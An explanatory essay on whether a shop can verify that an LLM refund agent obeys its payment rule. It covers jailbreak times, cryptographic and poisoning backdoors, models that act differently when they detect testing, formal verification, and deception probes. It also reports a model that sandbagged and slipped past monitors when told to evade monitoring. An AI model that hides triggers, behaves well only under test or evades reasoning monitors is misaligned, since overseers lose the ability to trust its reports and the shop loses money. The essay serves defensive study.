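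The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long experts need to get past a model's safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. However, the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time increased from minutes to several hours.

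The comparison covers two models and one kind of request, which developers have strong reasons to guard against. A refund agent may be much easier to fool. Even several hours of work may be worthwhile for a fraudster. If finding a working prompt took ten hours at an assumed 100 dollars an hour, and no code check stopped the payments, the fifth 240-dollar refund would cover the cost. The shop would then have to notice the pattern to limit its losses.

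### Hidden triggers

An outside fraudster has to search for a message that works, but whoever trained the model could have built one in. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that here decides whether to approve a loan. The firm later sells applicants a secret service. It tells them how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model always approves. Such a hidden mechanism is called a backdoor, and the argument that the bank cannot find it by testing has three premises:

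1. The firm that trains the model is dishonest and keeps a secret key.
2. One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers can use them to build digital signatures.
3. The bank can submit any inputs it likes and read the outputs, but it has only a realistic amount of computing power.

It follows that the bank cannot distinguish the altered model from an honest one.

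A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The trigger is an input that carries a valid signature, and the altered model contains only the public key. If the bank found an input on which the altered and honest models differed, it would have forged a signature. So if forgery is infeasible, finding the trigger is too, however the bank designs its tests. The shop's secret approval codes rely on the same kind of secrecy, but here it makes the tester's job harder. Blocking triggers after someone has used them does not help much, because old signatures do not help anyone predict a new one.

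The second premise, that one-way functions exist, is unproven but reasonable, since much of the security of online payments depends on it. The first premise, that the trainer is dishonest, is more doubtful when a shop rents a model from a large developer with a reputation to lose. It is more plausible for a small contractor or for weights uploaded anonymously. The theorem shows what a dishonest trainer could do, but gives no estimate of how many have done it.

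The third premise excludes an auditor who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from such an auditor, who might notice it even if unable to produce a trigger. A second theorem covers auditors with full access to the weights and training data, assuming that certain lattice problems are computationally hard. It applies to small networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws the first set of weights at random and does not update them. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. Unlike with the first backdoor, anyone who sees one triggered input can trigger this backdoor on other inputs.

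Both theorems concern classifiers. The first probably extends to the refund agent, since one can treat "Does the model propose this refund?" as a yes-or-no question. The second is harder to extend, because developers of language models adjust all the weights during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training.

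Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that backdoors planted by the common method of poisoning training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. The attacker adds labelled examples to the training data, and their labels are the only information about the trigger that enters training. The attacker therefore relies on ordinary training to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If training can learn the rule from 500 labelled examples, a defender with 500 such examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but had a rule the defender could not learn.

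This result could help a shop that has already caught several hundred triggered requests, but not one with a clean test record, which has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko's theorem is also about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

Some defences do not require anyone to find the trigger. An independent party could verify that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, but would also have to check where the random numbers came from. Adding random noise to an input and averaging the results gives a guarantee against triggers that change the input only slightly. However, the defender must know how large the change can be, and a dishonest trainer who learns the limit can exceed it. Retraining the model a little may have no effect. Goldwasser and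 colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives the same outputs but does not change under the usual method of further training.

They also identify a problem for proofs about networks. Suppose a training method always produced models that no small change to an input could fool. Suppose also that a dishonest trainer could produce imitations that were undetectable, even to someone reading the weights, but could be fooled by a small change to any input. A sound verification method would never certify an imitation as robust. If the method were also efficient, it would have to return "unknown" for nearly all the honest models too, since otherwise its certificates would distinguish them from the imitations.

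### Models that respond to signs of testing

A model can also behave differently under test without a secret key. Suppose every test customer quotes an order number that is not in the shop's database. If the core model follows the refund rule only for such numbers, it will pass every test but break the rule with real customers. Santos-Grueiro (2026) analyses this problem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, using the terms below.

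| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation regime (E) | A finite test procedure, with the set of conversations it can produce and observe | 10,000 scripted customers |
| Awareness signal (Z) | Information available to the model that is correlated with the evaluation regime | Order numbers that match nothing in the database |
| Indistinguishability set | All hypotheses about the model that predict the same test results as the true one | "It always follows the rule" and "It follows the rule if the order number is false" |

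A hypothesis here is a complete account of how the model would act in every possible conversation. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries any information about the test. It does not have to represent the situation as a test. A model that handles tidy requests better than messy ones would count, if the test requests were tidier than real ones. Santos-Grueiro's theorem can be set out as follows:

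1. The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of conversations.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which the model's behaviour depends on the signal.
3. Two of the hypotheses agree about everything the tester can observe but disagree about other conversations.
4. Therefore, no analysis of the test results can determine which of the two is true.

The proof is short. If each reply in the test is equally likely under both hypotheses, so is each possible set of results. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is hard to deny because it requires only that two such hypotheses be possible. That premise would hold even for a model that ignored every sign of testing and failed only when a customer mentioned boats. The tester could find that failure by adding conversations about boats, but a failure that depends on signs of testing is harder to find because every extra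 conversation of the same kind contains the same signs.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has railings in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent is careful everywhere, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few railings. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other agent 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the other 48.4 per cent.

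Santos-Grueiro then produced a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, that gives one harmless label when its system prompt states that it is under evaluation and another when the prompt states that it is deployed. It gave the expected label every time on new questions, so a current type of language model can contain such a switch. But this switch depended heavily on exact wording. When he reworded the system prompts, the model gave the expected label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases. It gave neither label in two-thirds of the cases, and gave the deployment label only once. He interprets the drop as a change of policy in about 84 per cent of cases, which seems too strong because most of those replies contained no valid label.

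Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained the model to have such a switch, so the demonstration proves that a model can have one but provides no evidence about how often models acquire one by accident. Counting how often a particular model's written reasoning mentions a test does not reliably show whether it behaves differently under test, because a model might mention a test and behave as usual, or behave differently without mentioning it.

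A more direct test is to compare the agent's behaviour in two runs of the same 3,000 conversations, one with false order numbers and one with realistic ones. Suppose the shop saw no breaches in the first run and 12 in the second. If the order numbers made no difference, each breach would be equally likely to occur in either run, and the chance of all 12 occurring in the second would be 1 in 4,096. This would be good evidence that the agent responds to that signal. Finding no difference would show only that this signal does not matter much.

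Tests can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real use. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The shop therefore can't assume that adjusting its test results in one direction will be enough.

### What can narrow the possibilities

One objection is that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence. Infinitely many laws of gravity fit all past observations but imply different future ones, and astronomers still predict eclipses with confidence. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges the similarity but answers that a language model's behaviour may depend on the procedure used to measure it, whereas a planet's motion does not depend on whether an astronomer is watching. The difference is real, but it is one of degree. Physicists also rely on many kinds of experiment, and a shop with only one kind of test has much weaker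 grounds for its prediction.

One might also reply that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. "The model follows the rule" is simpler than "The model follows the rule if the order number is false." Call these hypotheses H₁ and H₂. By Bayes's rule,

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(results given H₁) / P(results given H₂)

If both hypotheses predict a clean record, the last fraction is 1 and the tests do not change the odds. A shop that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of H₁ will still have odds of 99 to 1 after a million clean tests. Those odds may be reasonable, and the theorem does not imply that they should be even.

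Santos-Grueiro doubts that a preference for simplicity protects against conditional behaviour, because ordinary training on about 1,500 examples was enough to make his model switch behaviours. However, those examples directly rewarded the switch. A preference for simplicity matters most when the training data fit conditional and unconditional behaviour equally well, which his experiment did not test. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss conditional behaviour as too complicated for a small model to learn.

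More realistic tests help in a way that one can quantify. Let *R* indicate whether a conversation is a test or real use, and let I(Z; R) be the mutual information between *Z* and *R*, which measures how much the signal reveals about this. Let *V* be the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of actions in tests and in use. Santos-Grueiro derives the limit

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

If the input the model receives in tests is indistinguishable from what it receives in real conversations, the right-hand side is zero and the model must behave the same way in both. A standard result in probability theory gives a version of this bound that is easier to apply. Suppose tests and real conversations are mixed in equal numbers, and the best possible method of telling them apart from the model's full input is right with probability *a*. Then *V* is at most 2*a* − 1.

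This standard is hard to meet for rare failures. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives the shop a bound of 0.03 per cent. If the best guesser is right 51 per cent of the time, the bound for real use rises to 2.03 per cent, or about 20,000 failures in a million conversations. To add no more than 0.03 percentage points to the bound, the guesser's accuracy could not exceed 50.015 per cent. These figures assume a model that uses the signal in the most harmful way possible, which most models presumably do not. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation reduces the signal by reusing real conversations. But a shop that tests refunds without paying out money still needs an imitation payment tool, whose responses may differ from the real one's.

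Observation after release can separate hypotheses that the tests could not. The agent that took the shortcut over the lava would have had only about a 1 in 750 chance of completing ten deployment runs without a failure. Suppose that, under H₂, the refund agent breaks the rule in 1 per cent of real conversations. If the shop checks 300 real conversations and finds no breach, the odds favouring H₁ over H₂ increase about 20 times, from 99:1 to about 2,000:1.

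This works well for refunds, because the shop can check its payment records and a few mistakes cost little. It is much less useful when the first failure would be a disaster, or when the model's behaviour depends on something that has not happened yet, such as an unusually large order. Santos-Grueiro concludes that testers need to observe the model's internal activations as well as its replies, because two hypotheses that predict the same replies may predict different computations inside the network.

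## What can be proved about the network itself

A developer who holds a network's weights has the whole calculation that turns an input into an output. In principle, the developer can use it to prove things about inputs that nobody has tried, including those with a hidden trigger. Researchers in neural network verification choose a set of inputs and try to prove that the output meets a specification for every input in the set. They have had success with small networks and with small sets of inputs, but the refund rule involves a large network and a large set of inputs.

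### Pushing bounds through a network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Many networks consist mostly of sums and ReLUs. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.2. There are infinitely many inputs, but a verifier can reason about all of them together:

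1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1.
2. So x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
3. So each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1.
4. So y lies between 0 and 2.

This method, called interval bound propagation, proves that y is at most 2. That does not settle whether y can exceed 1.2, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The real maximum is 1, because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The bound is too loose because step 4 allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, even though at least one of them is always zero.

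The verifier can tighten the result by splitting the inputs into smaller sets and repeating the steps for each.

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | 0 to ½ | at most ½ | at most ½ | 1 |
| ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ | at most 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to ½ | ½ to 1 | 0 | at most 1 | 1 |
| ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 | at most ½ | at most ½ | 1 |

Every input falls in one of the four rows, so y is at most 1 and the specification holds. A verifier can also split on the state of a ReLU. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU returns zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. The other case is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Splitting wherever the bounds are too loose is called branch and bound.

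Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Write z for x₁ − x₂. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line (z + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

Here z cancels, and one pass gives the exact answer. Linear bound propagation works this way, recording both how each value depends on the inputs and how large it can get. In a large network, some of these linear bounds are still too loose, so the verifier has to split anyway.

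### Why exact answers are expensive

Each ReLU that can be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, credit Guy Katz and colleagues with showing in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete. This means you can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

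One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include a benchmark that does this with 3-SAT, a standard puzzle that asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The construction can go as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
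2. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes ReLU(c − a − b). With true and false values, this is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
3. For each variable, the network also computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. This rules out answers such as "half true".
4. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero.

A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The benchmark contains 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. Its designer knew the answers beforehand, so it can also be used to check whether a verifier's answers are correct.

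Networks trained for real tasks are usually easier than this, because many of their ReLUs stay on or stay off across a small set of inputs. Katz and colleagues exploited this in *Reluplex* (2017). Their verifier extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the algorithm lets the recorded input and output of a ReLU be inconsistent for a while, corrects them as it goes, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype's networks have 300 ReLUs each and are about ten times larger than those earlier methods could analyse. Some of the original proofs took days and some never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed under two minutes for each.

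### What current tools can handle

Eleven teams submitted tools to that competition in July 2026, up from eight the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In the main track it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. The table shows some of the problems the organisers set. The tools could not solve all of them.

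| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | The advice meets a stated condition throughout a range of aircraft positions and speeds |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | The label stays the same when some pixels, from a single one to all of them, change slightly |
| Two vision transformers | 2 and 3 layers | The label stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
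| safeNLP, a sentence classifier | 128 ReLUs | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |

Verification is further from handling language models than one might infer from VGG-16's 138 million parameters. Changing one pixel slightly gives a tiny set of inputs, and most of the network's ReLUs may never switch within that set. The vision transformers use the same basic design as language models, but their makers cut them down for verification. Each layer has three attention heads, which pass information between positions in the input, and a simpler form of normalisation. These models label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

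Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One image classifier trained this way for the competition labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0 per cent that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would make the label wrong. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Across six such networks, the tool failed to settle 5 per cent of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each.

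The safeNLP benchmark is the closest to a customer-service agent. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small classifier then labels the list. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. A proof covers all of the infinitely many lists in the box, but it doesn't cover the language model that produces them. It also may not cover a paraphrase that the designers didn't generate, because that paraphrase's list may lie outside the box.

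A verifier is a program, so it may contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools they ranked. The winner had one and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. People would then have to trust only the checker, much as they do with the seL4 proofs.

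### Certificates for language transformers

Transformers are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. A language model also receives tokens, which do not vary continuously, so verifiers vary the embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers that the network's first operation substitutes for a token.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied such a method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. They tested whether the most likely next token would stay the same if every number in every token's embedding could change by up to 0.002. They certified that it would stay ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens for 45 of 50 texts, and ahead of the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for 20 of them.

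These regions reach only 3 to 7 per cent of the way to the nearest embedding of a different token. They contain no other text, so each certificate covers only one text, the input the researchers started from. The certificates also fall slightly short of proof, because Zhang and colleagues estimated one of the error terms by sampling and doubled it for safety. They have a stricter formula they could use instead, and a search of 450 cases across two models found no counterexample.

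Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used regions that do contain other texts by taking, for each word, the embeddings of its synonyms and everything in between. Existing verifiers could not carry such a region through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff checked individual layers instead, with regions based on sampled activations. They hope to join these results into a proof about the whole model by showing that every possible output of one block of layers lies in the region already checked for the next. At one layer they examined, the checked region was still about five times too small.

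They also found that GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21 per cent of the sentences in which they replaced a single word with a synonym. For those sentences, the claim that harmless rewording does not change the prediction is false, so no sound verifier can prove it, however fast it is.

### The arithmetic that the computer performs

Most of these proofs treat a network's values as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers usually work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can matter. In standard double precision,

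(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

In the first sum, the computer has too few digits to store 2^53 + 1, so it rounds the result to 2^53. A graphics processor performs many additions in parallel, and their order can vary between machines and even between runs.

Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish soundness for the ideal network from soundness for the network that actually runs, since a verifier can have the first without the second. They built networks that exploit this gap. For example, a network could compute a sum like the one above and use the result as a switch, so that it behaves well in exact arithmetic and badly on a particular kind of machine. The hardware triggers this backdoor, so it needs no special input. Every verifier they tested missed backdoors of this type.

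A network that nobody has tampered with is much less likely to fail so badly, because rounding usually changes a decision only when two scores are nearly equal. But errors can still occur without tampering. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes efficient ways to find inputs that violate properties two verifiers had supposedly proved.

The competition's organisers have faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by an amount within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample cannot overrule another tool's proof. The organisers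 acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

One remedy is to include the machine, its number format and its order of operations in the description of the system. Another is to prove the property for every order that might occur, which Szász and colleagues argue takes much more computation. Developers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error they can bound. A shop that rents its core model from a provider cannot do any of this alone, because the provider chooses the machines.

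### Certificates obtained by sampling

One way to avoid bounding a large network layer by layer is to add random noise to its input and take a vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen and colleagues, gives the standard result. Take any classifier *f*, and define a smoothed classifier *g* that returns whichever label *f* gives most often when someone adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the input. Suppose that *f* gives the most common label with probability at least pA and any other label with probability at most pB. Then *g* returns the same label for every input within a distance

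R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The formula holds because the noisy versions of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. If the input moves by a distance *r*, the probability of the top label is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the probability of any other label is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These two bounds are equal when r = R.

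With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by 0.64 without affecting the label. If the attacker changed all 150,528 values of a typical image equally, the guarantee would cover a change of only 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, to each value. That is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

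In practice, the developer estimates pA by running *f* on many noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. This statistical bound is better founded than any the shop can get from test conversations, because the developer generates the noise and so knows exactly which population the samples come from. If all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the rule of three gives pA ≥ 0.9997, and with σ = 0.5 and pB = 1 − pA the radius is 1.72. Getting the same label on all of a million copies would raise the radius only to about 2.26.

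The method does not depend on the internal structure of *f*, so it works for networks of any size. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that it produced the first certificates for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that other methods could not handle. Its main drawback is reduced accuracy, because more noise gives a larger radius but also hides more of the picture. The certificate applies only to *g*, so a developer who deploys *f* without the noise and the vote gets no guarantee.

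There is less such work on language models. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies performance on perturbed versions of an example, allowing for a stated share of failures. It reports limited success with unmodified models on certain tasks.

### Erase-and-check

For text, "within a distance of 0.64" means little to a shop. A more natural set of inputs is "this request, plus up to 20 extra tokens", since some attackers take a request that the model would refuse and add a string of odd characters that makes it comply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) offers a guarantee against this, using a procedure called erase-and-check and any filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In the simplest case, where the attacker adds text only at the end, it works as follows:

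1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat this until 20 tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter called any of the 21 versions harmful.

If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of the versions is the original request. So if the filter recognises the original as harmful, the procedure will reject the altered prompt, whatever the attacker added. The proof takes one line and requires no knowledge of how the filter works.

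The proof does not cover how often the filter recognises an original request, so the developer has to measure that. If the filter caught 95 of 100 harmful requests in a sample, erase-and-check would catch at least those 95 after any addition of up to 20 tokens. The claim that it would catch 95 per cent of all harmful requests is statistical and depends on the usual sampling assumptions. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker adds more than 20 tokens or rewords the request.

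The main practical limit is running time, which depends on where the attacker may insert text. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20, the method needs 21 checks if the added tokens are all at the end and 1,811 if they form a single block anywhere. If they can be scattered throughout the prompt, it needs about 7 × 10^20. More checks also mean more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless texts could reject up to 21 per cent of harmless prompts after 21 checks, though the rate is probably lower because the versions checked resemble each other.

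This would help the shop only against attacks that hide a forbidden request behind odd characters. The customer who claims that a manager agreed by telephone has not done this. If we erase the end of the message, an ordinary complaint about a coffee machine remains, and the filter should let it through.

### Checking every decision in a small task

If a task has few enough situations, one can run the model on all of them. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do this with model checking, a technique that examines every state a system can reach. It requires a complete mathematical description of the task and an agent without memory, whose decision depends only on the current state. From these, the tool builds up the reachable states:

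1. It writes the starting state into a fixed prompt, such as a position on a grid with the rules of the game.
2. The language model replies, and a small program reads the chosen action from the reply.
3. The tool looks up every state that this action can lead to, with its probability, and adds any new ones to the list.
4. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left.
5. A model checker called Storm calculates the exact probability of ever reaching a forbidden state.

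In one task, Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a four-by-four grid of slippery ice to reach a goal while avoiding four holes. It moves in the direction it chooses only a third of the time. Four of the five language models had a 96 to 98 per cent chance of falling into a hole, compared with 18 per cent for a small network trained on the task.

The fifth, a version of Mistral, had zero probability of falling in. Its number of states and transitions matches a model that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge. The proof that it never falls in is correct, but it also never reaches the goal, because it can reach only four of the 16 squares and any route to the goal passes through at least seven. Similarly, a refund agent could satisfy the 200-dollar rule by refusing every request.

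These were small open-weight models running on modest hardware, and current models would presumably play better. Verification time depends mostly on the number of states, since each needs a reply from the model. The largest completed case, a simple stock-trading game, had 691 states and took about 11 minutes. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and ran out of time on the trading game.

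Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, and their result applies only to those replies. An agent that samples new tokens each time might act differently in the same state. Checking such an agent exactly would require the probabilities of its actions, which the software they used did not provide.

### What it would take to certify the refund rule

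Suppose the scaffold copies the approval record into a fixed field of the prompt. The shop could then state the property it wants:

for every conversation of at most N tokens in which the field says "no approval", the core model proposes a refund above 200 dollars with probability at most ε

The output side is easy to specify, because a program can read the amount from the tool call. The input side is difficult because a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try every possible text (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026).

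A verifier that reads the weights could use regions of embedding space instead. But a region that allowed any token in any position would have to include the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, and current bounds would probably be too loose over such a large region to rule out any reply. The certificates for GPT-2 covered regions much too small to include even the nearest other token. The verifier would also have to look beyond the next token and add up the probabilities of all replies that contain a forbidden call.

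Even a perfect verifier might only find that the claim is false. AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, and there is probably some conversation that would make the core model pay. The shop would then have to settle for a narrower claim, for instance that the model follows the rule with every customer who does not try to manipulate it. Nobody can write down the set of conversations with such customers, because a customer can tell the story of the telephone call in endlessly many ways, and no box of embeddings contains all of them and nothing else. The shop could have a second language model decide which conversations belong to the set, but the proof would then depend on another unverified network.

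The shop could certify an agent if it restricted what customers can enter. Suppose they fill in a form with only a whole-dollar amount up to 1,000 and one of ten product types, and the scaffold adds whether an approval exists. There are then 20,000 possible prompts, and at one second each, the shop could check the model's reply to all of them in under six hours. But if the decision depends only on those three values, a few lines of code could make the same decision.

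A language model is used because customers write freely. A proof for free text would need one argument that covers all of it, and that argument would probably have to start from an explanation of how the network reaches its decision.

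## Evidence from written reasoning and internal activations

A network's written reasoning or its internal activations could explain how it reaches a decision. Many core models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who has the weights can record the activations as the network runs. Either kind of evidence might distinguish two models that give identical replies in testing.

### Whether written reasoning shows the causes of an answer

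A core model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, becomes part of the input for its answer, so it can affect the answer. The rest of the input can also affect the answer, and nothing in the process ensures that the reasoning includes this influence. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what caused the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, an experimenter adds something to the prompt that changes the answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers that almost never mentioned what had influenced them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in prompts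 for models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

The shop could test the story about the telephone call the same way. If the agent pays when the message includes the story and refuses when it doesn't, the story caused the payment, whatever reason the agent wrote down.

How much a reviewer can learn from innocent-looking reasoning depends on how often a breach shows in the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning reveals a breach in a share *r* of the cases where a model breaks the rule, and never suggests one when the model follows it. Innocent-looking reasoning then multiplies the odds of a breach by 1 − *r*. The odds fall to a tenth of their previous value if *r* is 0.9, but by only a quarter if *r* is 0.25. A sentence such as "there is no approval on record, but I will pay anyway" is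 strong evidence of a breach in either case.

The share *r* roughly corresponds to what developers call monitorability, and it seems to have fallen in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, released in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Most of the evidence comes from these adversarial tests, but the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations.

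OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, because a model that needs written steps to solve a problem cannot leave them out. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. However, if the monitor relied on written reasoning, a model that revealed less in that reasoning would also have received fewer flags.

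A change in architecture may make a model's reasoning even harder to read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written tokens. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond written reasoning.

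### Linear probes

For every token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, the list has 8,192 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry *h* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = w(1)h(1) + w(2)h(2) + … + w(8192)h(8192) + b

To build a probe for deception, researchers collect honest and deceptive texts, record the model's activations for each, and fit the probe's weights so that deceptive texts score higher. They usually report the probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

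*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a study in which a probe of a model's internal activations detected deception with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The study appears to be a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still did not consider current probes sufficient as a robust defence.

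A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most bad cases when its false-alarm rate is set low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8 per cent of the bad cases at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. Suppose the refund agent breaks its rule in 1,000 of a million daily conversations. A probe with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations a day. It would detect at least 950 of the breaches at the rate Seth and Sankarapu cite, but only 189 at the rate in *AgentDecept*.

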